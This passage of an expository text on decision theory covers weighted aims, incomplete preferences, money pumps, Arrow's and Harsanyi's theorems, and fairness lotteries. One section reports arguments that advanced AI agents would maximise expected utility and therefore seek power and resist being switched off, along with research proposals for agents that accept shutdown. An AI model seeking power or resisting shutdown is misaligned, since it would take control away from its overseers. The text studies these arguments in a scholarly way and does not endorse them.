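where a job with top scores is worth 1 and a job with two zeros is worth 0. To find *a*, the analyst asks what chance of the perfect job, with the worthless one otherwise, she would find exactly as good as the bank. The same question about the library gives *b*. If she answers 30% both times, the bank and the library are worth 0.3 each and the school 0.304, so she should teach. If she answers 32%, they are worth 0.32 and the school 0.314, so she should not.

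The weighted sum is the special case in which *a* and *b* add up to 1. It requires Helen to be indifferent between a coin toss between the perfect job and the worthless one, and a coin toss between the bank and the library. A person who thinks money is not much use without time to spend it will prefer the first coin toss, so a weighted sum misrepresents her preferences.

The method assumes that Helen has answers to these questions, or can form them by thinking, and that her attitude to gambles on pay does not depend on her free time. An analyst can ask the same question in several ways and let her correct inconsistencies, which may be an excellent way to make up one's mind. But her choice of career depends on the difference between 30% and 32%, and if she can say only "about a third", the calculation is more precise than her preferences.

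### A vote among aims

A person might avoid formulas and choose whichever of two options is better on more of her aims. The mathematician Kenneth May studied the effects of this rule in an experiment he published in 1954, in which he asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time.

| | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| *X* | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
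| *Y* | Intelligent | Very good-looking | Poor |
| *Z* | Fairly intelligent | Good-looking | Rich |

Of three potential partners, *X* beats *Y* on intelligence and wealth, *Y* beats *Z* on intelligence and looks, and *Z* beats *X* on looks and wealth. Someone who always prefers the partner who is better on two of the three qualities will therefore prefer *X* to *Y*, *Y* to *Z*, and *Z* to *X*, and 17 of the 62 students had these circular preferences. Another 21 ranked the partners by intelligence and 12 by looks, while nobody ranked them by wealth.

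All 17 circles ran in the direction that counting qualities predicts. Careless answers would have produced circles in both directions, so these students were probably following a method. The experiment cannot show how common such circles are in life, because the choices were imaginary and the descriptions were designed to make a circle possible. It does show that a sensible-looking way of combining three clear rankings can fail to produce a ranking. Kenneth Arrow had already found the same problem in combining different people's rankings.

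### Putting one aim first

Helen could also rank pay above free time, so that free time matters only when two jobs pay the same. Her preferences would then be complete and transitive, and she would take the bank job. But like the filmgoer who always wanted to sit further back, she might have no utility function, because pay and free time can both vary continuously.

The continuity axiom of expected utility theory rules out preferences that give one aim absolute priority over another. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that a person who satisfies the other axioms chooses as if every result had a list of utilities instead of one. She averages each entry separately, compares two lotteries by the first entry, and looks at the next only to break a tie.

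Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, applied Hausner's result to long series of decisions, including those of artificial agents that learn from rewards. Their main case has one disastrous outcome, and any chance of it, however small, makes a lottery worse than every safe one. A safe outcome *o* gets the pair (0, *u*(*o*)) and the disaster gets (−1, 0), so the first entry of a lottery's average is the negative of the probability of disaster. The agent compares first entries before second entries, so it makes disaster as unlikely as possible and considers everything else only when choosing among equally safe plans.

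An agent who puts avoiding disaster ahead of gaining money cannot rank every lottery by a single number. Suppose the agent prefers a safe $100 to a safe $50, and a safe $50 to the disaster. Continuity requires some mixture of the $100 and the disaster to be exactly as good as the $50. No mixture is, because any chance of disaster makes it worse than the $50, and with no chance of disaster it is better.

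Engineers often avoid this problem by subtracting a penalty for risk. Suppose a delivery robot can take a safe route in 10 minutes or a shortcut in 6 minutes with a 1% chance of an accident. If an accident counts as 100 minutes, the shortcut's total is 7 minutes and the robot takes it. If an accident counts as 500 minutes, the total is 11 and the robot takes the safe route. For any fixed list of routes, a large enough penalty gives the same choice as putting safety first. But if a new 6-minute route opens with a 0.1% risk, it counts as only 6.5 minutes even at the higher penalty, so the robot takes it despite the risk. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

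To extend the result to a series of events, they assumed that past events do not change an agent's preferences about the future. The utility of an event *e* followed by a sequence *τ* is then

*u*(*e*, *τ*) = *r*(*e*) + Γ(*e*)*u*(*τ*),

where *r*(*e*) is the list of rewards for the event and Γ(*e*) is a table of numbers that discounts the future without letting a lower aim affect a higher one. If the process is finite and the agent discounts every aim, one fixed rule of action is best from every starting point, as it is when there is a single reward. This is not generally true of the more familiar method of maximising one aim while keeping another within a limit. There, the best rule may involve chance and may depend on where the agent starts.

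Ranked aims keep much of what makes maximising useful, but few people have them. Anyone who drives an extra mile to save a few pounds accepts a slightly higher risk of death for money. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that aims people cannot trade off at all may be uncommon.

### Jane and the extra penny

Some people can neither weigh nor rank their aims. Sugden imagines that Jane can choose between £10 for certain and a ticket that pays £15,000 if a fair coin comes up heads ten times in a row. She wants the £15,000 much more than the £10, but has only one chance in 1,024 of winning it. She cannot see how to balance these considerations and says she doesn't know which option she prefers.

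Under a theory that allows only preference and indifference, Jane must be indifferent between the ticket and the sure £10, because she cannot choose between them. If the sure sum rises to £10.01, she still cannot choose, so she must again be indifferent. By transitivity, she must then be indifferent between £10 and £10.01, but she is sure she prefers £10.01.

Sugden argues that, on Hume's view, nobody can call Jane irrational. She has no false beliefs and has made no mistake in logic, but her desires do not contain enough information to settle the question. If she has to choose, she may go by some accident of how the options are described, and she can admit that this is not a reason. Sugden offers one tentative defence of completeness, which is that an ideally rational or autonomous person would perhaps have reasons for all her choices, but he leaves open whether anyone can live up to that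 ideal.

Jane's answers would also make sense if she found the ticket and each sum equally good, as far as she could tell, and her indifference was not transitive. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives the example of someone who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar in her coffee and two, or between two and three, but can taste the difference between one and three. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, worked out which further assumptions about rationality are needed before cases like Jane's reveal incomplete preferences. They concluded that such cases need not be a problem for rational choice, and arguably are a problem only if the person's preferences are complete.

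### A set of utility functions

Von Neumann and Morgenstern also had doubts about completeness. In 1944 they wrote that a theory without it was possible and would lead to a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but they did not develop one because it would be more complicated and less satisfactory.

Aumann thought completeness the most questionable of the axioms, and wrote in 1962 that he found it "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". He kept the other main axioms, with a weaker form of continuity, and proved that there is still a utility function that gives a higher expected utility to whichever of two lotteries a person prefers. The function also gives different numbers to lotteries the person cannot rank, so a higher expected utility does not always indicate a preference. Jane could maximise such a function and never take an option when she preferred another. But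 several quite different functions would allow this, some favouring the ticket and some the £10, and her preferences do not determine which one to use.

In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved a theorem that represents the gaps as well. If a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the usual axioms except completeness, with a suitable form of continuity, there is a set *U* of utility functions such that

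she ranks *L* at least as high as *M* exactly when *EU*(*L*) ≥ *EU*(*M*) for every *u* in *U*.

Two utility functions are enough to describe Jane's preferences. One counts every pound equally, and the other takes the square root of her winnings, which gives large prizes much less weight. If the two functions rank a pair of options differently, Jane has no ranking of that pair.

| | Average in pounds | Average square root |
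|---|---|---|
| Ticket for £15,000 | 14.65 | 0.12 |
| £10 for certain | 10.00 | 3.162 |
| £10.01 for certain | 10.01 | 3.164 |

Both utility functions rank £10.01 above £10, but they give opposite rankings of the ticket and each sum. Including weighted averages of the two functions would not change which rankings all the functions share, because every weighted average preserves any ranking common to both.

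A similar result holds when the person has to supply her own probabilities. Nau's *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* shows that dropping completeness from the standard axioms gives a set of expected utilities in which the value of a prize may depend on which state occurs. Nau needs a stronger axiom to separate these into pairs, each made up of one probability distribution and one utility function. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory of Ellsberg's urn also uses a set, but the person judges each act by its lowest expectation and so can rank every pair of acts. Jane requires unanimity, which leaves some pairs unranked.

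These theorems describe people whose preferences have gaps but are otherwise orderly, which real preferences may not be. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports choices under uncertainty in which completeness and transitivity both fail. Theories with a set of utilities allow only completeness to fail, and theories based on regret allow only transitivity to fail. Earlier authors had shown that preferences can coherently lack both properties, but nobody had built a theory of that kind on the independence axiom and tested it.

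*Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* compares the complete and incomplete versions of the theory on data from three earlier experiments. It shows that without completeness, checking whether someone's choices fit any preference at all becomes computationally hard, and may even require infinitely many observations. A theory that lets Jane choose either way is more lenient, so her choices provide less evidence against it.

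### Maximal and optimal options

The economist Amartya Sen distinguished two meanings of "best". An optimal option is at least as good as everything available, and a maximal option is one to which nothing available is preferred. If preferences are complete, the same options are optimal and maximal. If preferences are incomplete, there may be no optimal option, but a finite set of options still has at least one maximal option as long as the person's preferences do not run in a circle. Offered all three options, Jane may take the ticket or the £10.01, but not the £10.

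Sen illustrated the difference between optimal and maximal options with Buridan's ass, which starved between two haystacks because it could not decide which was better. If the donkey cannot rank the haystacks, neither is optimal, but both are maximal because no other option is better. Starving is not maximal, since eating from either haystack is better. The donkey went wrong by waiting for an optimal option.

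Much of the definition survives if preferences are allowed to have gaps. A person with such gaps can still follow the rule "never choose an option if you prefer another", and can still make mistakes by breaking it. But where her preferences have gaps, the rule does not determine which option she should choose. Sugden finds it surprising that few theorists have been willing to accept that someone can be rational without having a definite answer about what to choose. He names the philosopher Isaac Levi as an exception.

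In *Hard Choices* (1986), Levi described people who must decide before resolving a conflict of values. His rule is stricter than Sen's. An option is admissible only if it is best under at least one weighting of values that the person considers permissible. Suppose Helen thinks the weight of pay could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. The bank and the library then each score between 3 and 7, depending on the weight, while the school always scores 4. She cannot rank the school against either of the others, so all three are maximal. But at every weight either the bank or the library scores at least 5, so Levi's rule excludes the school. If she still has several admissible options, Levi lets her use a further test, such as choosing the one whose worst result is least bad.

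A coin toss between the bank and the library has an average score of 5 at every weight, so Helen should prefer it to the school if she accepts the independence axiom and judges lotteries by these averages. But she prefers neither job to the school. Preferring the toss would therefore break a principle that Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, calls Negative Dominance. It requires anyone who prefers one lottery to another to prefer some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. Lederman proves that this principle conflicts with independence if preferences have gaps over a rich enough range of options.

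The conflict is an argument for completeness, because complete preferences avoid it. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, argue on similar grounds that no two things are incomparable in value. In place of independence, they assume that a lottery is better if it improves some people's prospects and leaves everyone else's equally good. But someone who accepts incomplete preferences can give up one of the other principles instead. Lederman's *Of marbles and matchsticks* is about a woman who loves marbles and matchsticks for quite different reasons. He develops a new theory of choice for people like her, and asks whether the puzzle shows that rational preferences must be complete. Helen can at least give a reason for preferring the toss, because it has the higher average however she ends up weighing pay against time. Negative Dominance looks compelling mainly to someone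 who compares results one at a time.

Philosophers disagree about what a gap in an agent's ranking of options is. A standard example compares a career as a clarinettist with one in law. Neither seems better, but they are not equal either, since a slightly higher salary in law would not make it the better choice. Many philosophers conclude that the two careers are incommensurable, meaning that no common measure ranks them. Ruth Chang thinks such options are comparable and stand in a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par".

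Ruth Chang argues that Mozart and Michelangelo, both great artists, are comparable in creativity even though neither seems more creative than the other or exactly as creative. A very bad sculptor is clearly less creative than Mozart, so the two are comparable. A series of sculptors, each slightly more creative than the last, could lead from the bad one to Michelangelo. If a small improvement cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, Michelangelo is also comparable with Mozart. Critics distrust the argument because it resembles the proof that adding one grain at a time never makes a heap. It may instead be vague whether Mozart or Michelangelo is more creative.

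A person may have no ranking of the two careers, or it may be indeterminate which ranking she has. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* maintains that this difference is crucial, because the usual argument that preferences must be transitive depends on which of these is rationally permissible. The choice looks much the same either way. Chang, though, holds that a hard choice is more than picking at random, because a person who commits herself to the clarinet can give herself a reason to play it that she did not have before. If so, she cannot find the answer in her existing preferences, however carefully an analyst questions her.

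### How a money pump works

The main argument for repairing such preferences is that people who keep them will lose money. Gustafsson begins with an example of circular preferences, set in 1955. A dean offers a scholar a full professorship at $5,000. She prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 because the pay is much better. She prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one because the title is better and the pay only slightly lower, and she prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. The dean charges her $20 for each change of contract. After three changes she has the contract she started with and is $60 poorer.

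A scholar who knew the dean's plan would see that the third change returns her to the full professorship, so she would take the assistant professorship and stop there. But the dean can reorder his offers. He first offers to confirm the full professorship for $20 and end the meeting. If she refuses, he will offer the associate professorship, and if she refuses that, the assistant one. If she refuses all three, she keeps the full professorship without paying.

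She works backwards from the last offer, where she would take the assistant professorship. At the second offer she would therefore be choosing between associate and assistant, and would choose associate. So at the first she is choosing between an associate professorship and a full professorship less $20. If her preference for the full professorship over the associate one is worth more than $20 to her, she pays for a post she could have had for nothing, although she foresaw every step.

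Gustafsson assumes that preferences are irrational everywhere if they would force their owner into an irrational loss in some possible situation, so he does not need to claim that anyone will meet such a dean. Like Broome, he counts two results as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. Someone may therefore prefer staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home, if staying at home is cowardly only when the alternative is mountaineering.

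### The pump against incomplete preferences

Jane's preferences are not circular, so an exploiter would need another method. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley uses the example of a person who cannot rank a Fabergé egg against her long-lost wedding album. She still cannot rank them if a dollar is added to the egg or taken away. If she were exactly indifferent between them, a dollar either way would give her a preference.

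Suppose an agent owns an egg. Someone offers her an album in exchange, and she accepts because she doesn't prefer the egg to the album. The same person then offers to return the egg for the album and a dollar, and she accepts because she doesn't prefer the album to the egg less a dollar. She now has the egg she started with and one dollar less. Thornley traces this scheme to Chang in 1997.

The scheme is a poor way to make money, because the owner can refuse either trade. If she stops after the first, the exploiter has only swapped an album for an egg. But Gustafsson argues that the two trades together are irrational, so at least one of them must be. The second is not, because by then she no longer has the egg, and a person should choose only by comparing what she can still get. The first must therefore be irrational. It is irrational even if she intends to keep the album, since what is rational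 now can't depend on what she will do later.

This gives him a rule of precaution. She should stop if going on might leave her with something worse than she could take now and cannot lead to anything she prefers. The rule protects her from the two-step scheme but exposes her to a longer one.

| | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First offer | Egg, less $1 | Second offer |
| Second offer | Egg, less $2 | Third offer |
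| Third offer | Album | Fourth offer |
| Fourth offer | Album, less $1 | Keeps the egg |

At the fourth offer she could accept or refuse. Refusing the third might therefore leave her with the album less $1, and couldn't get her anything she prefers to the album. So she takes the album as a precaution. The second offer is then a choice between the egg less $2 and the album, and again she could accept or refuse. Refusing the first might therefore leave her with the egg less $2, and couldn't get her anything she prefers to the egg less $1. She accepts the first offer for the same reason, and pays $1 to keep her own egg.

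### Remembering what one turned down

The obvious reply is that she could refuse the first two offers and then keep the egg or take the album. Thornley turns this into a general policy of never choosing anything worse than an option one has already turned down. In the two-step scheme, an owner who has given up the egg for the album will refuse the egg less a dollar. In the longer scheme, refusing the album commits her to keeping the egg at the end, so she has no reason to pay as a precaution.

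He also argues that the policy never makes her act against her preferences, provided that they are transitive and she knows what offers are coming. Suppose she turned down *A* and now has to choose between *B* and *C*. She would not have turned down *A* if both were worse. If *B* is worse than *A*, the policy tells her to take *C*. That would go against her preferences only if *C* were worse than *B*, but then, by transitivity, *C* would also be worse than *A*, and she would not have turned down *A*.

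The disagreement is about whether the past may affect what a person should do now. Gustafsson assumes that options she can no longer reach have no bearing on this, and he regards the egg, once she has traded it away, as a sunk cost. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* identifies this as the assumption that even his more far-sighted choosers share. Gustafsson defends it in a later chapter against McClennen's resolute choice, which means making a plan and sticking to it.

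But Thornley's policy is less demanding than McClennen's method. Rachael could not plan to drink the toxin, because on Tuesday she would have a reason not to. The owner of the album has no reason to prefer the egg less a dollar, so she gives up nothing she wants more by refusing it. If she may toss a coin between two otherwise unranked options, she may presumably consult her memory instead. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also concludes that the argument for completeness depends on such assumptions about how a person may choose.

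In *Money Pumps for Agents Who Are Ambiguity Averse or Ambiguity Seeking* (2026), Gustafsson and Adam Elga argue that under very general conditions a money pump also works against anyone who seeks out unknown odds or avoids them, as most people do with Ellsberg's urn.

### Coherence theorems and artificial agents

Thornley was replying to researchers who used money pumps to predict how artificial agents will behave. They argued that "coherence theorems" show that any agent which does not maximise expected utility is liable to follow a strategy when another would serve it better. They concluded that advanced agents would avoid that mistake and so would maximise expected utility. Some writers inferred from this that such agents would seek power and resist being switched off.

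*There are no coherence theorems* argues that no theorem establishes the first step. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem show which preferences a utility function can represent, but neither concerns losses. The complete class theorem does concern strategies that others beat, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Dutch book arguments show that a person can lose money for certain if her degrees of belief break the rules of probability, but they do not restrict what she wants. Gustafsson's arguments come closer, but they rest on assumptions that one can reject, and his arguments for the other axioms assume completeness. They also concern what reason requires of an agent rather than what a machine will do.

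John Wentworth and David Lorell defended the prediction in *Why Not Subagents?* They treated an agent with incomplete preferences as two parts that can each veto a change, like two people sharing a pizza who change the topping only if both prefer the new one. These vetoes can block bargains that would benefit both parts. If one part of Helen cared only about pay and another only about free time, each would veto the other's favourite job and Helen might stay at the school, although both parts would do better on average if she tossed a coin between the bank and the library. She can avoid this by comparing whole plans, including the coin toss, before she starts refusing jobs one at a time.

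Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) proves a general result of that kind. The agent considers the plans still open to it, sets aside those it finds unacceptable, and avoids any of the rest that was previously worse than another remaining plan. Such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when chance affects the results. The proofs require only that no cycle of preferences and indifferences contains a strict preference, which is a weaker condition than full transitivity.

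Some researchers want artificial agents to have gaps in their preferences. Thornley has proposed designing an agent that lacks certain preferences, so that it will willingly shut down when someone presses a button. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets out what the design has to achieve: the agent should let people switch it off, neither block nor trigger the switch itself, and otherwise do its work well. With "non-Archimedean" utilities, no amount of one good makes up for a loss of another, as with ranked aims.

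The proposal would fail if the gaps in the agent's preferences closed as it made choices. An owner who swaps the egg for the album and then refuses to swap back for the egg minus a dollar looks like someone who prefers the album. After enough such refusals, she might behave as if she could rank everything. Petersen answers with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare hay with water. Once the mule starts walking, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it chose its direction arbitrarily, and either direction was open to it. The same is true of an agent that plans for all its possible choices.

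An agent that meets options it had never thought of is a harder case, because it could not have planned for them. Petersen proves that in such cases, if there are no chance events, the agent's choices close no gaps in its preferences unless new options appear. The proof also shows that if new options do appear, the number of options the agent cannot compare limits how far the gaps can close, so some sets of options remain unranked however many choices the agent makes.

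## Combining several people's utilities into one function

Helen could settle the conflict between pay and free time by deciding how much each mattered to her. When Robinson Crusoe and Friday both want to fish, neither can settle the matter for both of them this way. If they counted as one agent with one utility function, they would face only an ordinary maximum problem. Team reasoners in the Hi-Lo game already have such a function, because both players rank the results in the same way. Crusoe's and Friday's rankings conflict, so someone would have to combine them into one function.

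### Majorities that go round in a circle

Voting is the obvious method. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo have to decide what to build on a vacant plot.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Park | Library | Pool |
| Ben | Library | Pool | Park |
| Cleo | Pool | Park | Library |

Suppose that, of three voters, Ann and Cleo prefer the park to the library, Ann and Ben prefer the library to the pool, and Ben and Cleo prefer the pool to the park. Each voter has transitive preferences, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, so no utility function can represent them. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785. May's students produced the same cycle when they compared marriage partners two at a time and preferred the one who was better on more qualities.

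The three can still reach a decision by voting on two of the options and then putting the winner up against the third, but whoever sets the order of the votes determines which option wins. If they start with the park and the library, the pool wins. If they start with the library and the pool, the park wins, and if they start with the pool and the park, the library wins.

Circles do not always arise. Suppose the three are choosing how much to spend, and each has a favourite sum and likes other sums less the further they are from it. The middle of the three favourites then beats every other sum in a majority vote.

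### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could reliably turn people's rankings into a group ranking. In the version now standard, the rule must meet four conditions.

- The rule produces a complete and transitive group ranking, whatever complete and transitive rankings the members have.
- If every member prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two.
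- No member is a dictator, someone whose preference between any two options always becomes the group's.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four conditions if a finite group of at least two members has at least three options.

Majority voting fails the first condition, and points systems fail the third. Suppose five people each give 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and none to their third. Three of them rank the park first, the library second and the pool third, while the other two rank the library first, the pool second and the park third. The library wins by 7 points to the park's 6. If those two people now move the park above the pool, the park wins by 8 points to 7, even though nobody has changed how they rank the park against the library.

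The proof is short for a group of two. Suppose the rule follows Ann's preference when she prefers the park to the library and Ben prefers the opposite. Let Ann rank the park first, the library second and the pool third, while Ben ranks the library first and the other two in any order. The group prefers the park to the library, because the rule follows Ann's preference, and the library to the pool, because both members do. By transitivity, it must prefer the park to the pool, even if Ben disagrees. By the third condition, this must hold wherever Ann and Ben rank the library. Ann therefore decides between the park and the pool on her own, and similar steps extend her power to every pair. The park would also end up above the pool if the rule instead ranked the park and the library equally. In larger groups, similar reasoning narrows down the people who can decide until only one is left.

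Arrow's rules take only rankings as input, so they cannot take into account that Ben may need the library for his work while Ann would barely notice the difference. *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) attributes this to the strict standards of evidence in Arrow's and Samuelson's early work, when both treated a ranking as the most one could learn from a person. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's conclusion still holds when the rule uses utilities measured by each person's choices between gambles, if those utilities cannot be compared between people.

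### Harsanyi's weighted sum

Arrow assumed that a group's members rank options whose results they know. In 1955 Harsanyi considered groups that rank lotteries, and reached a more encouraging result. Suppose the group and all its members obey the expected-utility axioms, and the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant that doesn't affect any choice.

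For example, Ann and Ben can each get a bicycle, a book or nothing, and both rank them in that order. For each of them, the bicycle has a utility of 1 and getting nothing has a utility of 0. Ann finds the book as good as a 60% chance of the bicycle, and Ben finds it as good as a 30% chance, so the book has a utility of 0.6 for her and 0.3 for him. The group's utility is 1 if both get bicycles and 0 if both get nothing. Comparing two coin tosses gives the group's utility if both get books. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) uses this method in a similar case.

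| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First toss | Both get a book | Both get nothing |
| Second toss | Only Ann gets a book | Only Ben gets a book |

Whichever toss is used, Ann and Ben each have an even chance of getting a book. Both people are therefore indifferent between the tosses, and so is the group. Since the group ranks lotteries by their average utility, a book for each of them must be worth as much to the group as a book for Ann alone plus a book for Ben alone.

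Let *w* be the group's utility when Ann gets a bicycle and Ben gets nothing. Ann is indifferent between a book and a 60% chance of a bicycle, and if Ben gets nothing either way, he is indifferent too. The group must be as well, so a book for Ann alone is worth 0.6*w*. If *v* is the group's utility when only Ben gets a bicycle, a book for him alone is worth 0.3*v*. Two books are therefore worth 0.6*w* + 0.3*v*, and in general

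group utility = *w* × Ann's utility + *v* × Ben's utility.

Unanimous indifference alone allows a weight to be zero or negative. Both weights are positive if the group also prefers any lottery that is better for one person and no worse for the other. To simplify the argument, the example assumes that any result for Ann can occur with any result for Ben, but mathematicians have also proved the theorem without assuming this.

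Von Neumann and Morgenstern had mentioned a weighted average as one possible way to rescue the slogan about the greatest good for the greatest number. Under Harsanyi's conditions, the group's utility must be a weighted average of its members' utilities. Helen could value having pay and free time together more than the sum of their separate values, but the group cannot combine its members' utilities in this way. If it placed extra value on Ann and Ben both getting books, it would prefer the first toss to the second, although neither Ann nor Ben does.

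### Comparing one person with another

The theorem does not determine the weights. If there is only one book, giving it to Ann is worth 0.6*w* and giving it to Ben is worth 0.3*v*. Two bicycles are worth 1 to the group, so *w* and *v* add up to 1, and Ann should get the book if *w* is more than 1/3. Two planners with different weights can therefore satisfy all of Harsanyi's conditions and still give the book to different people.

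Equal weights can be unfair, because they treat the difference between a bicycle and nothing as equally important for both people, even if Ben needs a bicycle to get to work and Ann would ride hers twice a year. Ben's utilities could just as well run from 0 to 10, and a weight one tenth as large would then lead to the same decisions. A weight therefore has no meaning until someone has compared Ann's scale with Ben's, which Jevons thought nobody could do.

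Harsanyi answered that anyone who accepts his conditions must act as if they could compare different people's utilities, just as someone who obeys Savage's axioms acts as if they had probabilities. This is true, but it does not help a planner decide which comparison to make. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, point out that Harsanyi recognised in 1955 that each observer would have their own weights. They regret that he later gave up this insight by choosing utility scales on which the weights were equal.

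Harsanyi had a separate argument for equal weights. An impartial observer would judge a society as if she had an equal chance of being any of its members, with that person's tastes and position. If she obeys the expected-utility axioms, she will rank societies by their average utility. But she would have to compare being Ann with a book to being Ben with a book, the comparison that was in doubt. Mongin and Pivato suspect that her imagination has limits, since nobody can take on all the relevant traits of Cleopatra or Shakespeare. They add that if observers may choose their own probabilities of being each person, as Savage's theory allows, each observer will again have her own weights.

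In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng defends comparing utility between people, which many economists reject. He draws on Francis Edgeworth's idea of counting the smallest increases in happiness that a person can notice, which gives everyone the same unit. But Gustafsson and Kowalczyk observe that if Ann can detect finer differences than Ben, the same rise in income will count for more when it goes to her.

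Another objection, from Sen, is that a utility scale based on gambles shows how a person ranks lotteries but may not measure how well off they are. Suppose well-being can be measured, and everyone's utility is the square root of their well-being. If two people have 5 units of well-being each, their utilities add up to 4.47. If one has 10 and the other has none, the sum is only 3.16, although total well-being is the same. Harsanyi's formula then favours the worse off, whereas a utilitarian, who adds up well-being itself, would rank the two cases equally. Sen's objection weakens Harsanyi's claim to have justified utilitarianism, but it does not show that the group lacks a function to maximise, because a sum of square roots is one.

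### One bicycle and a coin

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond questioned whether a group should obey the expected-utility axioms. Suppose there is only one bicycle, Ann and Ben want it equally, and the group thinks it equally good for either of them to have it. The group could give it to Ann or toss a coin. Many people would say the coin toss is better because it gives Ben a chance. But if each outcome has a utility of 0.5 for the group, the toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. The independence axiom requires the group to be indifferent between the two options. The mother in Machina's example breaks the axiom in the same way, because she would rather toss a coin for a treat than give it to either child outright.

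Lotteries of this kind have a long history. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, recount that after a ship sank in 1841, a seaman helped force some passengers out of an overloaded longboat. The judge at his trial held that the crew should have drawn lots, because people with equal rights deserve equal treatment and because a lottery guards against partiality.

Harsanyi replied to Diamond in 1975, arguing that someone who decides for a group must meet the same standards of rationality as anyone else. Sen answered that this begs the question, since the dispute is about what those standards are. Harsanyi also asked why an official lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". Ann and Ben did not choose their talents or their circumstances, so on this view chance has already given each of them an opportunity.

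Epstein and Segal partly agree, since they see no need for another lottery if nature has already given two people equal chances. But this reasoning implies that equal chances matter, and Harsanyi's weighted sum gives them no value.

Another objection to the coin is that it could never settle the matter. If tossing is better than giving the bicycle to Ann, it should still be better after Ann has won the toss, so the group should toss again, and so on for ever. Epstein and Segal answer that Ann and Ben no longer have equal claims once Ben has had his chance and lost. They show that a group can value fair chances consistently if its utility is a suitable quadratic function of the members' expected utilities, such as the product of Ann's and Ben's. Giving the bicycle to Ann yields 1 × 0 = 0, while tossing the coin yields ½ × ½ = ¼. Planning to toss again if Ann wins would give her a ¼ chance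 and Ben a ¾ chance, for a product of 3/16. The group therefore does best to toss once and accept the result.

To do this, the group has to consider what might have happened, much as the owner of the wedding album in Thornley's example remembers the egg she turned down. That seems more reasonable for a group than for one person, because Ben really did have a chance of the bicycle. Diamond's case is therefore a good argument against requiring groups to maximise expected utility, though a group that tosses the coin still has a function to maximise.

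Anyone who accepts that equality matters must also decide when to measure it. Mongin and Pivato discuss a case where one policy gives Ann a utility of 3 and Ben 1 for certain. Another gives 4 to one of them and 0 to the other, depending on a coin toss. The coin toss gives them equal expected utilities of 2, but the result is more unequal than under the first policy whichever way the coin lands. Harsanyi's equally weighted sum is 4 in every case.

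### When people disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. In Savage's theory each person has their own, and the theorem then breaks down.

Suppose Ann thinks there is a 60% chance of rain and Ben thinks there is a 40% chance. They could agree that Ann gets a bicycle if it rains and Ben gets it if it stays dry. Each then sees a 60% chance of getting it. If they swapped the conditions, each would see only a 40% chance. Both therefore prefer the first arrangement, but a group utility function that values Ann getting the bicycle and Ben getting it equally must rank the two arrangements equally, whatever probability the group gives to rain.

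In this case the group could avoid the problem by giving Ann more weight than Ben and assigning rain a high probability, but no such adjustment works in general. In 1995 Philippe Mongin considered two people who obey Savage's axioms, have different tastes and agree about at least one pair of acts. He proved that a group can obey the axioms and respect all their unanimous preferences only if the two people have the same probabilities. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser had reached a similar result in 1979, using assumptions that included a version of Arrow's third condition.

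The problem arises because each person's expected utility multiplies tastes by beliefs. Adding up Ann's and Ben's expected utilities gives her wishes a weight of 0.6 and his 0.4 if it rains, and the reverse if it stays dry. The group's taste for the two awards would then depend on the weather, even though neither person's does. If Ann and Ben had the same probabilities, these would factor out and leave Harsanyi's weighted sum. If they had the same tastes, those would factor out and leave a weighted average of their beliefs.

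Changing the theory of choice does little to resolve the conflict. It remains even if the sure-thing principle is replaced with the much weaker rule that one act is better than another if its result is better in every state. Mongin and Pivato note that many alternatives to expected utility include this rule and so face the same conflict.

### The duel

The remaining option is to question whether a group should respect every unanimous preference. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who have agreed to a duel that either can still call off. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to being killed. Each is 85% sure he will win, so the duel is worth 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10 to him, and both want to fight.

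Averaging the two men's beliefs gives each an even chance of winning the duel. Their average utility is −2 if they fight, whoever wins, and 0 if they don't, so a group that averages both beliefs and utilities will oppose a fight that both men want. The men agree only because their opposite beliefs about who will win offset their opposite wishes about who should, which Mongin called spurious unanimity. Gilboa and colleagues argue that this agreement does not justify the duel, but they don't claim that the duel should not take place.

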